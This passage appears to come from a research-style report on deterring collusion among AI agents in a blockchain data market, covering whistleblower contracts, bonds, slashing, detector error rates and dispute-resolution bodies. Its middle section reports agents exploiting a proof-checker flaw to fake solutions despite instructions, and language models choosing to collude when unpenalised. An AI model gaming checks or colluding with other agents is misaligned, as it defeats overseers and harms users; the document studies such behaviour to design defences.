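The clouds can undo this with a contract of their own that makes collusion the best choice for both. The ringleader offers a $2 bribe, and each cloud locks a further $50, which it forfeits to the other if it doesn't send the wrong answer. The ringleader's partner now earns $12 by colluding and loses $36 by being honest while the ringleader cheats.

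Dong and colleagues counter collusion with a third contract, between the client and the first cloud to report. The reporter still sends the wrong answer as agreed, so it keeps its $50 and the bribe, but it separately gives the client the correct answer. The client then calls in the third party, refunds the reporter's lost deposit and pays it a reward. The reporter ends up with $16, compared with $12 if it had colluded without reporting, and the ringleader loses $37. A ringleader that foresees this never makes the offer. A cloud that falsely reports collusion forfeits $25, the third party's fee.

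Each of the three contracts cost less than $1 to set up and run on Ethereum in 2017, and the colluders' contract cost the least, at $0.42. The results depend on separately owned clouds, an honest client and a task with one correct answer. Reported freight rates roughly meet the condition of having one correct answer because someone can eventually check them, but a seller's price does not, since no third party can recompute what it should have been.

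### An anonymous report with a reward

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, designed a similar scheme for embodied agents, which are AI systems that control robots or vehicles. It allows more than two colluders and tries to hide which of them reported. If five agents colluded and each deposit were $10,000, it would work as follows:

1. Every agent locks an entry deposit when it joins.
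2. The reporter tells the system's manager how many agents are involved. It uses a ring signature, which proves that someone on a list of agents signed the message without revealing who. A tag derived from the signer's private key exposes any attempt to report twice.
3. The manager opens a contract and pays in $50,000, one entry deposit for each colluder. The reporter adds a reporting deposit of $10,000 from a fresh address.
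4. The reporter sends encrypted evidence that names the members and describes what they plan to do. The manager watches whether they do it.
5. If they do, the manager takes all five entry deposits, including the reporter's, so that the reporter looks like the others. The contract pays $60,000 to the fresh address, which leaves the reporter $40,000 better off. If they do not, the manager keeps the reporting deposit.

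Only the first valid report earns the reward. Putting the contract on the blockchain took about 94,700 gas, or roughly $0.30. Dong and colleagues' contract for reporters needed about 2 million gas for the same step, partly because it checks cryptographic proofs itself. In the newer scheme, the manager checks the signatures and evidence off the chain.

Liu and colleagues assume that the manager is honest, arguing that a dishonest one could sabotage the system without any help from colluding agents. This may be reasonable in a warehouse whose owner runs the robots. In the market of 1,000 agents, the assumption contradicts the distrust that justified using a blockchain. The contract guarantees that payments follow the manager's ruling, but not that the ruling is correct. A manager that rejects a true report also profits by keeping the reporter's deposit.

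### What the experiments tested

Liu and colleagues simulated ten agents that chose among 1,000 tasks worth 100 each, with deposits of 1,000. Without collusion, the agents completed 70.5 per cent of the tasks. When two colluders physically blocked the others, completion fell to 62.3 per cent, and a report brought it back to 70.5 per cent. When colluders steered tasks towards one another, completion rose to as much as 73.5 per cent, so a detector that tracked total output would have missed this collusion.

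In these runs, the researchers placed one whistleblower in each group, so the results show what a report can achieve but not whether an agent would choose to make one. Some runs also included two false reporters. The manager rejected all their reports, so these runs don't show what happens when the manager makes mistakes.

Another test let language models decide whether to collude. With no deposit, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 always colluded. With randomness set to zero, Gemini stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek at 2,000. Removing anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 from 63 to 85 per cent, and removing the reward raised GPT-5.4's rate at a deposit of 500 from 53 to 67 per cent.

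These deposits are far below what the researchers' proof requires. Their formula sets the deposit at half the number of tasks multiplied by the profit per task, which comes to 50,000 in this simulation if the tasks cost nothing to perform. The models seem to have reacted to the description of the penalties more strongly than the calculation warranted. Another model, or the same one with a different prompt, might need a much larger deposit.

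The researchers also set up two robot arms and a robot car, each controlled by a model. One arm offered the car a share of its profit to block the other arm, and the car started an auction between the two arms. Once the instructions included deposits and rewards, the models said they would not collude. This shows that the rules can change what models say and do in a small demonstration where no owner has real money at stake.

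### False accusations and late reports

A reward for reporting also gives agents a reason to lie. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, a false accuser risks only one deposit, however many agents it names, so an outsider that falsely accused 39 sellers would stake $10,000 to win $390,000. Such accusations would be profitable on average if the manager wrongly accepted more than one in 40. The market could require a larger deposit for each additional name, but then a member might be unable to afford to report a large coalition. A cap on the reward would reduce the incentive to lie without raising the cost of an honest report.

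An accuser can also easily pass the manager's test, which is whether the accused do what the report predicted, by guessing well. Suppose an accuser hears that the company selling satellite images of Rotterdam to A, B and C is about to raise its prices. The accuser falsely reports that the three have agreed to charge 8 cents from Monday. On Monday their costs rise and they all charge 8 cents, so three honest sellers lose their bonds.

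A real member might collude for months, keep the profit and then report. Liu and colleagues prevent this by paying nothing once the collusion has begun to cause damage. That may suit robots that announce a plan before they act, but a price cartel causes damage with its first sale, so almost nobody would have a reason to reveal an established one. The truck maker MAN received immunity for exposing a cartel that had run for years, and a protocol should encourage reports of that kind.

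Idowu and colleagues suggest that rewards should shrink with delay. The contract could also deduct the reporter's profit from the collusion. A seller that sold 800 answers a day at 3 cents too much for six weeks would have overcharged buyers by $1,008. Calculating this requires only a rough estimate of the competitive price, because the deduction is small compared with a reward of several thousand dollars.

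Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect rewards. The agents cannot gain as a group if the reward comes entirely from the bonds of those the report exposes. Any subsidy from the market's own funds would make such a gain possible again.

### How a coalition can insure itself against betrayal

A coalition can ask its own members for collateral and confiscate it from anyone who reports. Liu and colleagues answer that the other members will not know whom to punish, and put the chance of identifying the reporter among ten agents at 10 per cent. But only members knew the plan, so in a coalition of five each of the others has just four suspects, and in a coalition of two the other member knows who reported. The reporter must also fund a fresh address, and the funding trails that help to link Sybil accounts could lead back to the reporter. Liu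 and colleagues propose sending the money through a service that mixes many users' funds, but do not give details.

Members could also try to discredit a report by abandoning the plan, so that the manager sees nothing happen and keeps the reporter's deposit. Liu and colleagues reply that members who pull out would forfeit their collateral to the reporter. This protects the reporter only if the coalition has collected collateral and its rules give the reporter what those members forfeit.

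Anonymity does not protect a reporter against a group deposit like the one in Chung and Liu-Zhang's model. Every member loses that deposit if the protocol slashes any of them, so nobody needs to identify the reporter. The same method seems to work against Dong and colleagues' scheme. When the two clouds' answers match, the client calls in the third party only after a report, so the clouds could agree that both lose their $50 whenever that happens. The reporter would then lose $34 overall instead of gaining $16.

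Such insurance becomes more expensive as a coalition grows. If a reporter receives all the other members' bonds, each member's collateral has to exceed that reward. The three sellers at Singapore would each have to lock up a little over $20,000, which costs about $1,000 a year at 5 per cent interest. Keeping the price at 8 cents earns each of them an extra $22 a day, or about $8,000 a year. In a coalition of 40, each seller would have to lock up more than $390,000, at a cost of $19,500 a year, which is more than collusion would earn them if the extra profit were the same. Members would also risk losing their collateral whenever the detector caught one of them without a report. Informer rewards are therefore more promising against a large group of separate owners than against two or three.

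### Why a contract can enforce a cartel

A smart contract carries out whatever rule it contains, including a rule against competing. D could publish a contract that keeps its price at 8 cents while E and F charge the same, and cuts it to 4 cents for a week if either charges less. E and F then know that D will carry out its threat. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) proves that giving one player such a contract is equivalent to letting that player commit to a strategy before the other moves. Economists call this player a Stackelberg leader. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023) studies this kind of commitment in the markets where users bid for space in a block.

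According to *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the field, Schrepel argued in 2019 that a blockchain could record any sale at a price other than the agreed one, and a contract could punish the seller automatically. No member could change the terms afterwards. The review classes this as informal reasoning, but the mechanism would be simple to build in the market of 1,000 agents because every quote is already on the chain.

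A cartel can enforce its price more easily than the protocol can enforce a ban on collusion. The cartel's contract only has to check whether a posted price is below 8 cents, which takes one comparison and no oracle. The protocol has to determine whether 8 cents is too high and why the sellers charge it.

A public cartel contract is excellent evidence of collusion. If the sellers' registered accounts have locked money in a program that penalises price cuts, anyone can read the agreement. A careful coalition would therefore use fresh accounts, a private blockchain or encrypted terms. Dong and colleagues' contracts already hide the answers they depend on, using cryptographic commitments that only their owners can open. A coalition member can open its own commitments, so a would-be informer has evidence worth selling.

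### What a report would have to prove

To pay an informer without relying on a manager, the protocol's code must be able to check what the informer submits. For example, if E used the key that controls its bond to sign a message promising to charge 8 cents, the code could verify the signature. If a cartel contract holds money from new accounts, the code could also check secrets, revealed by a member, that tie those accounts to registered sellers.

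A coalition member could expose false freight reports with a sealed prediction. Before the hourly round, the member would post a cryptographic hash of the statement "these eleven reporters will all submit $2,613". After the round, the member would reveal the statement, and the contract would compare it with the reports. Eleven honest reporters are very unlikely to agree on such an odd number by chance, though they might all copy it from one broker's feed. The seller's guess that Rotterdam's prices would rise to 8 cents would be much weaker evidence, because the number is round and the rise had an obvious cause.

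Chat logs are weaker evidence because an agent can invent a convincing conversation between 40 sellers in a few seconds, so an unsigned log should lead only to an investigation. Idowu and colleagues expect AI agents to offer summaries, probabilities or internal states that are hard to validate, whereas a human informer could supply emails and testify.

Agents that collude tacitly have no agreement to hand over, and D's notes would show only what D expected E and F to do. Idowu and colleagues add that an agent may have no internal representation of collusion, in which case it could not act on an offer of leniency.

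A proposal by Banerjee rewards a price cut instead of a confession. If one member of the coalition cuts its price and the others then cut theirs to punish it, the platform makes up the first member's lost revenue. In theory, the others see that punishment no longer works, prices fall to the competitive level and the platform never has to pay. The platform needs only public prices to apply the rule. In a real market, though, rivals also match price cuts to keep their customers, so the platform could end up subsidising ordinary competition.

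### When one owner runs every member

Dong and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both assume that colluders have separate interests. If one person owns all 40 sellers, that owner gains nothing by having one account report another, because the owner would both receive the reward and pay the penalty.

The reward then works as insurance for the owner. Without it, an owner who expected the detector to catch all 40 accounts would lose $400,000. If one account could report the other 39 and collect all their bonds, the owner would lose nothing. With a reward of half their bonds, the owner would lose $195,000. The protocol should therefore pay well below the full value of the bonds and refuse rewards once anyone has opened a case. It would be more honest to address the offer to the owner, as LayerZero did when it let owners who confessed keep a share of their tokens.

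The useful informer here is a person, such as an employee or a contractor. Idowu and colleagues cite research on US financial regulation which suggests that paying informers a share of the fines brings in substantially more good tips. An insider with access to the owner's systems might also be able to supply proof that a contract can check. The contract would choose a random message, and the insider would sign it with the private keys of all 40 accounts, showing that one party has access to them all. A wallet service that holds its customers' keys could do the same, so the accused would still need a chance to answer. Rewarding this kind of proof would also reward anyone who stole the keys.

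### Agents that reported without payment

The theory of leniency assumes that agents maximise profit. In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, in which some agents exposed cheating although nobody had offered them a reward. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes how 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. The agents could use a public board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs, and their instructions forbade cheating.

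The agents had solved 37 problems correctly when one of them found a flaw in the program that checked proofs. The flaw let an agent redefine the symbols in a theorem so that the statement became trivially true. The system automatically copied accepted proofs into the library, where other agents found and learned the trick. Within about 27 minutes, the group had used it to "solve" the remaining 34 problems.

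| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working without noticing |

One whistleblower privately warned its peers, filed bug reports and stopped work in protest. Another tested the flaw, declined to use it and posted a public warning. Others wanted the organisers to cancel the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. None of this stopped the cheating, because agents could not remove a false proof or penalise anyone, and no one read the complaints during the run. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

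The study is encouraging for a protocol that depends on informers, but most of the whistleblowers were not members of a coalition. Some had a grievance because they had lost problems to the cheats. A seller outside a price cartel may not have that grievance, because it can raise its own price when the cartel does. The evidence was also unusually good, since any agent could open a suspicious proof and test it. No agent had an owner who stood to lose a bond or who had told it to keep quiet.

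In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) reports a case that is closer to leniency. At least two converts, which had used the exploit themselves, also sent the organisers technical reports on how to fix the flaw. They received no immunity or reward. Two agents are too few to estimate how often members would inform on a coalition, but they show that an agent that has taken part may still report.

The honest agents that turned to cheating also show how a missing penalty can change an agent's behaviour. Each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted proof, so honest agents kept losing to cheats. One convert saw that no agent had been penalised for cheating and concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Agents in a market that collected reports but did not act on them could reach the same conclusion.

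The DeepMind researchers recommend monitored communication channels and graduated sanctions, according to The Indian Express. They argue that agents without a legitimate channel will build hidden ones. For the market of 1,000 agents, this suggests two ways to report. An agent willing to report without payment could send a free tip without first risking $10,000, but the tip could only prompt a closer look. An agent that wanted a share of the bonds would still have to post a deposit and supply proof.

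## How large should a penalty be, and what do false accusations cost?

A fine deters an agent only if the agent would lose more by colluding, on average, than it would gain. Suppose colluding brings an agent a gain of G each week, the detector flags a colluding agent with probability d, and each flag costs a fine of F. Colluding stops paying when

d × F ≥ G

The smallest fine that deters is therefore G/d. The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who applied it to crime in 1968.

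Honest agents pay too, because the detector sometimes flags them by mistake. If it does so with probability f each week, the smallest deterrent fine costs an honest agent, on average,

f × F = G × f/d

The loss to honest agents depends on the ratio of the false accusation rate to the detection rate. A detector that misses many colluders can therefore still take less money from honest agents than one that catches more, as long as it makes very few false accusations.

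### Twenty colluders among 1,000 agents

Suppose 20 of the market's 1,000 agents collude, each gains $500 a week, and the market's bond is $1,000 instead of $10,000. The designer can make the detector sensitive, so that it catches most colluders, or cautious, so that it rarely accuses innocent agents.

| | Sensitive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging a colluder each week | 80% | 40% |
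| Chance of flagging an honest agent each week | 1% | 0.1% |
| Smallest deterrent fine | $625 | $1,250 |
| Honest agent's expected loss per week | $6.25 | $1.25 |
| Colluders flagged per week | 16 | 8 |
| Honest agents flagged per week | about 10 | about 1 |
| Share of accusations that are right | 62% | 89% |
| Honest agents flagged at least once in a year | 41% | 5% |

At a weekly false-positive rate of 1 per cent, 980 honest agents produce almost ten false flags a week, against 16 correct ones, so more than a third of the accusations are wrong. If each week's errors are independent, an honest agent has a 59 per cent chance (0.99⁵²) of getting through 52 weeks without a flag.

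The cautious detector costs honest agents a fifth as much, but its fine is larger than the bond. A contract can't take more than the bond, so each colluder would face only a 40 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and would still gain $100 a week on average. Raising the bond to $1,250 would remove that gain. At 5 per cent interest, the extra $250 costs an honest agent $12.50 a year, while the cautious detector saves it $260 a year in expected fines. A much larger bond is harder to justify on these numbers, since locking up $10,000 costs about $9.60 a week, more than the expected fines under either detector.

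The 62 per cent figure also applies only if no agent has reacted to the fine yet. As the fine deters more colluders, a larger share of the flagged agents will be innocent. If all 20 colluders stopped, the sensitive detector would still flag about ten agents a week, all of them innocent.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The calculation treats each week as a separate case. If a pricing detector needs six weeks of quotes, a colluder can collect $3,000 before the first accusation, so the fine would have to be $3,750 at 80 per cent detection.

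Errors are also unlikely to be independent. If the same ten honest sellers look suspicious every week because they share a supplier, each would owe $32,500 a year, while most honest agents would never be flagged. The average loss would still be about $6.25 a week, but none of the ten would stay. Many errors can also happen in the same week. If a satellite company raised its prices and the detector flagged all 40 sellers at one port, fewer than a third of that week's accusations would be correct.

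A coalition's gain may lie outside the protocol, where the contract can't measure it. Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024), in *STAKESURE*, call a blockchain economically safe when an attacker's minimum loss is greater than its maximum possible gain, including gains made elsewhere, such as from bets on the token's price. Eleven freight reporters with bonds of $10,000 each have $110,000 at risk in total, which deters gains of up to $88,000 if the detection rate is 80 per cent. The market could cap how much insurance on its own chain depends on a single freight rate, but it couldn't cap bets on that rate in other markets.

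Some agents may not respond to fines. In Cahyono's experiment, an unexplained penalty had no significant effect on agents that had got used to approving unchecked work. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that severe collusion fell from 50 to 5.6 per cent of runs when software explained the violations and imposed sanctions.

### Who has actually lost stake

Ethereum has slashed very few validators, partly because it slashes only for attributable faults. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) defines accountable safety, the standard behind such rules. If an attack makes the chain inconsistent, cryptographic proof must identify at least a set number of the attackers, and the chance of wrongly identifying an honest validator as an attacker must be negligible.

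By 15 May 2023, Ethereum had slashed 248 validators, 230 for conflicting votes and 18 for conflicting blocks, according to *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023). Other participants reported about 81 per cent of these faults within ten slots, or two minutes. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* puts the total at 414 by February 2024, out of about 1.17 million validators that had posted stake. Rated's *Slashings*, a live record, showed 573 in June 2026, from 151 incidents, the largest involving 77 validators.

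Consensys writes that, as far as it knows, every slashing up to February 2024 resulted from an operational error. Consensys may be biased because it is a staking company, and an attacker would have good reason to call a failed attack a mistake. But the incidents of 2025 and 2026 are also consistent with operational error.

| Incident | What happened | Validators slashed |
|---|---|---|
| Ankr, September 2025 | A second copy of the validators ran during maintenance | 39 |
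| Single validator, same day | It signed two conflicting votes; cause not settled | 1 |
| Solstice, December 2025 | Votes failed for over six and a half hours | None reported |
| Operator for Lido, April 2026 | A corrupted database stopped validators from voting | 0 |
| MetaMask, autumn 2026 | Rewards of 18 validators went to an outsider's account | None reported |

The September 2025 slashings affected validators on SSV Network, which spreads a validator's work across several operators. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) reports that Ankr, a staking company, had also been running 39 of the validators outside the network. It shut down the affected operators within half an hour of the first alert. In the other case, SSV Network's logs contain only one of the two signatures, so the second probably came from elsewhere. SSV Network had an interest in clearing its software, but EthStaker's *Mass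 Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025), a community notice, also attributes the slashings to operator error. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reports that one validator lost 0.3 ETH, then about $1,300. Its total of $52,000 assumes the others lost the same amount.

The two outages cost little. Solstice (2026) put the damage from its outage at 1.0772 ETH and promised to repay it. *[Post-Mortem] Execution Layer Data Corruption Incident* (2026) reports that the operator in the April 2026 case repaid 0.9778 ETH of missed rewards.

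The MetaMask case is the only one in the table that looks like an attack. Protos' *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen* reports that the diverted rewards were worth less than $1,000. MetaMask withdrew 17,000 validators in response, which lengthened the wait to leave Ethereum's validator set from three and a half days to almost two weeks. Ethereum doesn't slash validators for sending a reward to the wrong account, so a count of slashings can miss a theft.

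Other networks add little to the record. Solana's slashing penalties aren't in force. EigenLayer, which lets people pledge their Ethereum stake to other services, switched on slashing for more than 190 services in April 2025, according to The Defiant's *EigenLayer Activates Mainnet Slashing on April 17* (2025). EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet* explains that each service defines its own faults, so it is hard to count faults consistently across services.

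The lack of known attacks may mean that slashing deters them, or that few people have tried. Either way, Ethereum's slashing record is not evidence of how a pricing detector would perform. In 14 months, the sensitive detector would wrongly accuse as many agents as there have been validators slashed in Ethereum's history.

### Warnings, withheld pay and repeated flags

Even if collusion harms the market that colluders earn from, that harm may not deter them without fines. Deb and colleagues show why in the case of validators whose tokens would lose value after an attack. A briber offers each validator slightly more than its normal reward if the attack fails and a tiny sum if it succeeds. Accepting leaves a validator better off in both cases, because a successful attack destroys the value of everyone's tokens, including those of validators that refused. In the shipping-data market, a seller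 that stays out of a cartel would likewise suffer if buyers left.

Withholding future pay is milder than taking a bond. Avalanche, another large blockchain, can reduce a validator's reward if its uptime is below 80 per cent of other validators' uptime, according to *Towards an Optimal Staking Design* (2024). Alston and colleagues do not count a smaller bonus as a penalty, because it takes nothing the participant already owns. They also note that many networks suspend a validator instead of expelling it.

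Fining an agent only after several warnings can greatly reduce wrongful fines, and a warning does an honest agent almost no harm. Suppose the market warns an agent at its first two flags and fines it at the third within 12 weeks. With the sensitive detector and independent errors, an honest agent would be fined in about 0.02 per cent of 12-week periods, while an agent that colluded in four of the 12 weeks would be fined about 82 per cent of the time.

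A colluder could stop after its second flag and wait for the flags to expire. At 80 per cent detection, it would collude for about two and a half weeks in every 12, so even warnings that carry no penalty would prevent most of the collusion. But sellers that look suspicious every week because they share a supplier would reach three flags in three weeks. Their second and third flags would add no evidence, so a reviewer should find out why the first one occurred before the contract counts any more.

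*Proof of Useful Attestation* (2026), a design for a blockchain that stores signed statements called attestations, sets larger fines for offences that are harder to prove, which could be dangerous for honest participants. The smallest fine is for including an attestation with an invalid signature, which anyone can check. A larger one applies when a validator leaves out certain kinds of attestation significantly more often than the rest of the network does, after allowing for fees. The largest is for validators that inflate their reputation with attestations from signers they control. The protocol would detect this from links between addresses.

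The proposal justifies this order by saying that the violations become more difficult and more damaging. The deterrence condition also supports larger fines for faults that are harder to detect. But the heaviest fines then rest on the weakest evidence. The design still lists the limit on false positives as "to be added", and without it nobody can calculate what the fines would cost honest validators.

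### How stake and probation share the work

*A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) models a combination of fines and probation in networks that pay people to run equipment such as storage drives or wireless hotspots. In each period, a provider decides whether to do the work properly, then passes or fails an audit. After a failure, the contract takes a fraction λ of the provider's stake S, and the provider earns less until it passes n audits in a row.

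An honest provider fails with probability η and a cheat with a higher probability P, so cheating adds only P − η to the risk. For each kind of cheating, Qazi divides the gain Δ by this difference. The largest result is the deterrence ratio:

Γ = max of Δ / (P − η)

With the sensitive detector, Γ is 500/0.79, or about $633. This is slightly above the earlier $625 because an honest agent also has a 1 per cent chance of a fine. Under the model's assumptions, honesty pays at every stage exactly when

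λS + δΦ ≥ Γ

where Φ is the future income that a failed audit costs the provider, measured at the stage where this loss is smallest, and δ is the value today of a dollar earned one period later.

If a week on probation cost a seller $300, the contract would need to take only about $333 of its bond. A wrongly flagged seller would still lose $633 in total. Probation therefore reduces the collateral agents need, but not the cost of a false accusation. Testing each agent in only one randomly chosen week out of four would leave an honest agent's expected weekly loss unchanged, because the total penalty would have to rise to about $2,532.

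Probation works only if an agent earns enough that the prospect of losing the income deters it. Qazi gives an example in which honest work costs 10 units per period, a provider could earn 2 elsewhere, audits wrongly fail 5 per cent of honest providers, and Γ is 20. The stake can't exceed 10. The table compares this case with two other stakes under the same formulas.

| Stake | Pay on probation | Pay in good standing | Average pay |
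|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 33.1 | 32 |
| 10 (Qazi's example) | 13.5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| 20 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Without any stake, the network would have to pay sellers more than three times the cost of their work. A seller that profits 1 cent on each of 1,000 answers a day earns $70 a week, so a week's suspension would replace only $70 of a $633 penalty. Letting sellers earn higher profits would make suspension a stronger deterrent, but the protocol exists to prevent excess profits.

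In Qazi's model, a single period of probation is best, even though a longer probation would cost the provider more. If every step of a longer probation pays equally little, a provider on the first step has less to lose from failing again, because passing would only move it to another badly paid step. With the example's numbers, four steps weaken the threat to a provider on the first step by about 26 per cent. Honest providers would also spend 19 per cent of their time on probation, instead of 5 per cent. With weekly periods and a 1 per cent false-positive rate, four steps would weaken the threat by only about 3 per cent.

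An agent can also escape probation by opening a new account. Qazi requires returning to cost at least as much as the agent gains by escaping, and counts the slashed stake as part of that cost. But a slashed seller must also replace that stake to keep its old account, so a new one may cost little extra. Qazi also assumes that each piece of hardware has only one identity, but a software agent has no hardware to tie its identity to. The market could start every new account on probation, but this would include honest newcomers.

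Very large penalties may also lead honest agents to accept losses in order to look safer, a problem Qazi excludes by assumption. A Rotterdam seller whose costs rose to 7 cents might keep charging 5 cents for a week so that its price didn't rise with its neighbours' prices. It would lose money on every answer, and buyers would underestimate its costs.

No penalty works if cheating does not increase the chance of failing the audit. Even large bonds would not deter a coalition that adds enough noise to its prices to resemble honest sellers. Qazi considers networks that check work by sampling its output the hardest to protect, because as imitations improve, P − η approaches zero and Γ grows without limit. Detectors that rely on price patterns have the same weakness.

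The model is purely theoretical. It treats each provider separately and assumes that auditors tell the truth and that conditions such as demand vary independently between providers. It therefore leaves out coalitions and shared cost increases, which a collusion detector most needs to tell apart. Its formulas are still useful for checking whether a proposed bond is far too small.

### Using slashed money to compensate the victims

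Ethereum destroys the stake it slashes. Deb and colleagues object that this hurts the attacker but leaves the victims with their losses. They propose using slashed stake to insure people who transact on the chain. Their goal, which they call strong cryptoeconomic safety, is that no honest user loses money even when an attacker does not care about profit.

The insurance can't pay out more than the contract can take. Deb and colleagues estimate that an attacker who finalises conflicting blocks would lose one-third of all stake. In June 2023 Ethereum had about $33 billion staked, so the attacker would have lost about $11 billion, while the chain held some $410 billion in assets. They argue that this gap is less alarming than it looks, because an attacker can profit only from transactions that trigger an irreversible step elsewhere, such as an exchange paying out dollars.

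Compensation would be affordable in the shipping-data market. If each of 40 sellers overcharged its buyers by $1,008, as in the earlier six-week example, the total would be $40,320. A $10,000 bond from each seller would cover this almost ten times over. The chain records who bought what, so the contract could repay each buyer once someone had estimated the competitive price.

The contract should refund buyers only the overcharge and destroy any fine beyond that. If buyers shared the whole $400,000, they would gain far more from a cartel accusation, true or false, than they had lost to overcharging. A coalition could also buy its own answers to claim part of the money. Limiting refunds to the overcharge removes most of this incentive, because the coalition would only get back the extra it had paid to itself.

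STAKESURE deals with faults that signatures can prove. If the evidence is statistical instead, some of the compensation would come from innocent sellers, so the contract should repay buyers only after any dispute is settled.

### When a rival makes the accusation

A deposit can discourage false accusations, but if it is too large it also discourages well-founded ones. Suppose a successful accuser earns $300 and an unsuccessful one loses the deposit. Accusations based on the sensitive detector succeed 62 per cent of the time, while invented ones succeed 10 per cent of the time. Accusers who rely on the detector would break even with a deposit of about $490, and liars would break even at about $33. Any deposit between these amounts would deter liars without deterring accusers who rely on the detector.

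Suppose the liar competes with the accused and would gain another $5,000 from driving it out of the market. Lying would be profitable unless the deposit exceeded about $589, but with a deposit that large, an honest accuser relying on the detector would lose money on average. No single deposit could therefore deter the rival without also deterring honest accusers. The market would have to reduce what a rival can gain, for example by letting the accused keep selling during the challenge window and by never expelling a seller on statistical evidence alone.

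A rival can also manufacture the evidence. It could open three accounts that copy an honest seller's price within seconds for several weeks, so that the detector finds a group of four. If the contract fined every member $625, the rival would pay $1,875 for its three accounts, which might be a good price for removing a competitor. The order of the price changes would do little to clear the victim, because the leader of a real cartel also moves first.

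### Which honest agents leave first

*Towards an Optimal Staking Design* describes a trade-off in the size of penalties. If the number of validators stays the same, harsher slashing makes a network safer. But honest validators can also lose stake, so harsher slashing discourages some from joining, and fewer validators make the network less safe. The right level depends on how much participation falls as penalties rise, which the designers of a new market would have to measure.

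False fines would probably drive out small participants first. An honest seller that makes $70 a week would lose an average of 9 per cent of its profit to false fines from the sensitive detector, and a single fine of $625 would take about nine weeks of profit. If errors were independent, about one honest agent in ten would be flagged at least twice in a year. A company with 40 accounts would pay the same average per account, but its fines would total about $250 a week, which it could treat as a predictable cost.

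On Ethereum, solo stakers account for 227 of the 573 slashings that Rated records, and for 18 of the 27 in the six months before June 2026. Individuals therefore bear a substantial share of the losses even under rules that are easy to follow, though we can't conclude that solo stakers make more mistakes without knowing how many validators they run. EIP-7716 would add a risk that individuals can't control, since a home operator could lose about three weeks of rewards for being offline during somebody else's outage.

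The market could lower this risk by making fines proportional to sales. A seller with a tenth of the business can gain only about a tenth as much from collusion. If it could gain $50 a week, a fine of $62.50 would be enough to deter it, and its expected loss from false accusations would fall to about 63 cents a week. A large seller couldn't avoid the rule by splitting into ten accounts, because the ten smaller fines would add up to the original one.

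If small sellers left, the remaining sellers could collude more easily and would gain more from it. The smallest fine that deters collusion would then rise, and so would its cost to the honest sellers that stayed.

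## Who decides disputed cases, and who may change the rules?

More than a third of the sensitive detector's accusations would be wrong, so somebody has to hear the accused before the contract takes any money. A market could leave the decision to fixed code, its token holders, a randomly chosen jury or a committee. If all of these fail, users can move to a copy of the chain.

| Decider | Example | Time taken | What a coalition needs to win |
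|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | Ethereum's slashing rules | Minutes | Enough validators to keep the evidence out of blocks |
| Token holders | Juno, 2022 | About seven months from discovery to penalty | Most of the votes cast |
| Random jury | Kleros | Days or weeks | Most of the seats on one jury |
| Committee with a veto | Services on EigenLayer | Up to about 14 days | Enough members to approve or block a penalty |
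| Split of the chain | Ethereum, 2016 | About a month | Most users, exchanges and stablecoin issuers |

Code can decide cases well when signatures prove the fault. Ethereum slashed Ankr's 39 duplicated validators without anyone judging the company's motives. In a price-collusion case, code can only compare a score with a threshold, so whoever chose the threshold effectively decides the case.

### When token holders vote

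UMA is an oracle whose token holders settle disputed facts. Polymarket, where people bet on events, uses it to settle bets. Someone proposes the result of a bet and posts a $750 bond. If anyone challenges the result, UMA's token holders vote on it. In March 2025, a bet on a deal between Ukraine and the United States settled as "yes" although no one had confirmed a deal. Cryptonewz (2025) reports that many users suspected a large UMA holder of swinging the vote. Polymarket agreed that the bet had settled too early but denied that this was a market failure and refused refunds.

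Buying such a vote could be affordable. Later that year, a bet on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit attracted $242 million in trades, while all UMA tokens together were worth $95 million, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. The $242 million overstates what a corrupt voter could win, because it counts money that changed hands several times. At the token price then, half the tokens would have cost less than $50 million, although buying so many would have pushed the price up. The ten largest voters held about 6.5 million tokens, or 30 per cent of the average turnout, so they needed only about 4.3 million more for a majority at that turnout.

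Turnout can be much lower. In February 2026, members of Balancer, a trading protocol, voted on a reward for recovering money lost in an exploit. The Defiant's *Balancer DAO Caps Recovery Bounty at 10% After $128M Exploit* reports that only nine votes were cast, and one carried over 76 per cent of the voting power.

Juno, a blockchain in the Cosmos family, used votes to take tokens from a suspected Sybil owner. It had given free tokens, capped at 50,000, to people who staked another token, and had excluded exchanges. In October 2021, users noticed that several recipients had pooled their tokens. By March 2022, the combined wallet held 3.1 million tokens worth $105.9 million, according to Stockhead. The first proposal put to voters was to cut this to 50,000, on the grounds that one party had gamed the distribution, whether or not it had meant to.

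Blockworks' *Juno’s DAO Votes To Confiscate $35M in Tokens From Whale* reports that the charge changed after the wallet's owner, CCN, explained that it managed money for clients. Many in the community came to accept that CCN had not gamed the distribution, but argued that it had never qualified because it was an exchange service. CCN offered to split the tokens equally with the community and used the disputed tokens to vote for the offer, which failed. Its plan to pass the tokens to its clients after identity checks won only 3.6 per cent. On 29 April, 71.2 per cent of the vote approved an upgrade that would move about three million tokens to a community wallet.

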